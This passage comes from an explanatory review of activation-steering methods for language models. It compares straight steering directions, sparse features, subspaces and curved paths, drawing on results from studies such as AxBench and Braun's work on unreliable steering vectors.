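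In one of two further tests on other kinds of structure, the team assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk over the grid as its prompt. The activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one of the sheet's coordinates changed the model's position in one direction on the grid and hardly changed it in the other, while straight paths again made the position jump. The grid exists only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned its layout in training.

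The other test used a small network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced blurred or ambiguous cars and then a sudden jump, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. These frames are good evidence. The correlation of 0.99 that the team reports between distances on the activation and output curves is less informative, because they computed the "output" probabilities for position from distances between activations.

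### What the energy measures

The results support curves for intermediate values, but there are several reasons not to read them as a general victory over straight steering.

Both paths start and end at the same averages, so someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday gains nothing by following the curve. A high energy means the outputs along much of the path are mixtures that the model rarely produces. The energy doesn't measure whether the days come in order. If the output switched instantly from Monday to Thursday, the energy would be close to zero, since both outputs are natural. The evidence for smooth, ordered change comes from the probability plots.

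The curved path also uses more information, because the spline passes through all the averages while the straight line depends on only two. A chain of short straight steps from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday would use the same averages as the spline, and on the weekday circle the vector's length would never fall below 0.90 along the chain. So the comparison is better evidence for passing through the intermediate averages than for using any particular curve between them. An analyst with seven well-labeled day features could build the same chain.

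Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so an edit at layer 28 changes an answer that is nearly finished. Feucht and colleagues found that in this model the circle for the answer becomes readable only after the model has finished adding. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only outputs, not the intermediate variables a model uses to compute them. They also studied only the next token, and only concepts whose order they already knew.

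In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to drop the last requirement. They trained a small network, called an encoder, to map activations to points that are close together when the activations lead to similar outputs. They then looked for the shortest path between two activations, using the encoder to measure length. This requires a list of the possible answers, but not their order or labels for individual prompts.

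On the same four tasks, the learned paths did better than both the straight line and the spline on two and worse on the other two, letters and ages. Their outputs were more natural by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Oozeer and colleagues point out, because their method replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation while the other two changed only 64. The weekday result also rests on just 49 distinct questions, each in 21 wordings. Still, the results show that an analyst can sometimes steer along a curved path without fitting a curve by hand.

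### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Steering can also change a second variable by accident. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely match the distribution, and its activations encode both the mean and the standard deviation. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations traced a curve.

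One experiment moved activations for a mean of 300 toward those for a mean of 700, to produce predictions with a mean of 500. Moving them along a straight line produced the right mean, but the predictions were spread much too widely. Moving them along a spline through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread close to 100.

An even mixture of the two original distributions shows how this could happen. Each distribution has a standard deviation of 100, but the mixture has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. An analyst who checked only the mean would think the edit had worked.

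A wide spread can also occur naturally. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own predictions moved to the new mean quickly but stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. The extra width apparently reflected uncertainty about which distribution the numbers came from. Straight steering may therefore produce similar uncertainty rather than nonsense, which is a failure only if the analyst wanted the model to predict a mean of 500 with confidence.

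Sarfati and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each of nine means and steered along the difference between the probes for means of 300 and 700. This too widened the spread. Interpolating smoothly between all nine probes kept the spread steady, but only for means between 300 and 500. This gives some support for steering with many directions together, since the nine probes tile the curve much as features do.

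The study covers only numbers, and finding a similar scale for ordinary language is harder. Even with numbers, adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread did not reconstruct the activations for every combination of the two. An analyst who wants to control both therefore needs data on their combinations.

### The case for a single direction

Most steering experiments target properties such as refusal, honesty or a topic, for which nobody has a scale with known values. A direction is much easier to find, because a difference of means requires only examples with and without the property. If the property is a ray, with strength as its only coordinate, steering in a straight line is also correct.

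In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They took the concepts from feature labels in Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse dictionaries for these models. For each concept, they had a language model write 144 training examples, half showing the concept. They then asked the steered models to follow ordinary instructions while expressing the concept.

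Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. A model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore scores 0. Wu and colleagues separately tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text.

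| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature that best detects the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

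The last five methods all steer with one direction, so the benchmark mostly tests how to choose a direction rather than whether to use one. ReFT-r1 scored more than three times as high as the sparse features while using the same kind of edit. How well a method detected concepts was a poor guide to how well it steered. The linear probe was among the best detectors but had the lowest steering score in the table, which fits the earlier distinction between a direction for reading a concept and a direction for changing it.

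Prompting did best overall. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to control models through features, but it is less relevant to an analyst who changes an activation to test a hypothesis, because a prompt can change the output without revealing which internal variable was responsible.

### Choosing features by their effects

Features did poorly partly because researchers chose the wrong ones. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which respond to particular tokens, from output features, which make particular tokens more likely. In Gemma 2, strongly amplifying a layer 8 feature that responded to the word "primary" made the model repeat "school" over and over. A layer 22 feature promoted words for hair but was not most active on those words. Amplifying it to a suitable strength led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl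 whose hair was a mess.

To find output features, they amplify a feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether the tokens it should promote become more likely. This takes one model run per feature. Input features are mostly in early layers and output features mostly in late ones, and few features are both. An analyst who picks a feature by reading the texts that activate it is therefore likely to pick one that steers poorly.

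The table compares their scores on AxBench, for the larger of the two Gemma models, with the original ones.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse features, only those with a strong output effect | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

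Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold, but at layer 31, about three quarters of the total gain over the original result appeared without the filter. Other differences in how they steered must therefore also matter. Filtering out features also removes their concepts, so the filtered average may cover an easier set of concepts than the other scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got a similar improvement by labeling features differently. They matched features to the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to LoRA on several sites but still did worse than prompting. Adding a test of each feature's effect on the output helped only a little, which suggests that many features had failed on AxBench because their labels were wrong.

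These results show that a dictionary contains features that steer well. They are weaker evidence that an analyst can steer toward a concept chosen in advance, because both studies kept the features that worked best or had the best labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. It suggests adding features whose directions are similar to that of a probe for the concept, since a dictionary may have split the concept across several entries.

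### Why a direction works on some prompts and not others

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviors such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behavior, Braun averaged the difference between the activations for the two answers over 250 questions and added the result to the model's activations at layer 13. This made the desired answer *less* likely on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

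Two measurements of the training activations predicted which behaviors would be easy to steer. The first is how closely the individual differences align with their average. Suppose two questions give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If the differences are instead (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), the average is (0.2, 0) and the similarity is only 0.20, so the steering vector points in a direction far from both differences.

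The second measurement is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the groups' average positions along the vector, and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

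More data would probably not solve the problem, since about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector for most behaviours. Braun also tried seven kinds of training prompt, including some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and each shifted the model the wrong way on 29–43% of test questions.

Braun concludes that one direction is too simple for many of these behaviours. The weekday circle is an extreme example. A steering vector for "one day later" would be the average of the seven steps from one day to the next. Those steps lead back to the starting point, so they add up to zero, which makes the steering vector zero.

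But disagreement can also arise because the questions in a set involve several unrelated behaviors, or because the differences mostly reflect other features of the text. Fitting a curve would not help in either case. An analyst can use Braun's measurements to tell when a vector is likely to be unreliable, but not to decide what to use instead.

### Comparing the views

Side effects are a problem for every view. One cause is that concepts share dimensions, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also points out. Side effects also get worse with stronger steering. In AxBench, responses followed the instructions less well as steering strength increased, with every method. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

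| View | What the analyst needs | Precision | Typical side effect | Use when a concept has no known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | About 150 pairs of examples | Makes a property stronger or weaker on average | Changes overlapping concepts, and works backward on some prompts | Yes |
| Sparse features | A dictionary, and a test of each feature's effect on the output | Varies widely between features | Leaves other features for the same variable unchanged | Yes, if the dictionary has a suitable feature |
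| Subspace | Labels, or pairs of inputs that differ in the variable | Sets a value that the model has produced on another input | Copies other variables if the subspace is too large | Yes, for swapping and removing |
| Curve | Averages for many values, usually with their order | Can set values between the averages | Gives wrong values where the curve fits badly | Rarely |

A subspace offers the best balance of effort and precision for changing a known variable, unless the analyst needs intermediate values. A trained direction is the natural first choice for a loosely defined property such as politeness. If the only aim is to change the output, the analyst should try a prompt before either method.

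We don't yet know whether following curves would improve steering for properties like refusal or sycophancy. Wurgaft and colleagues leave these properties for future work because they don't appear in the output as simply as weekdays do. *PersonaManifold* (2026) offers some early evidence from the personas that language models can adopt. For some pairs of personas, the straight path crossed regions where the researchers had observed no personas, and the model behaved incoherently there. For other pairs, the straight and curved paths were almost the same.

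The study uses the ratio of the curved distance to the straight one to tell these cases apart. For weekdays, the ratio is 1.03 between neighbors and 1.38 between Monday and Thursday. An analyst with examples of mild, moderate and strong sycophancy could estimate the ratio before choosing a method. A single direction would lose little if the ratio were close to 1, but a much larger ratio would justify collecting the extra examples needed to fit a curve.
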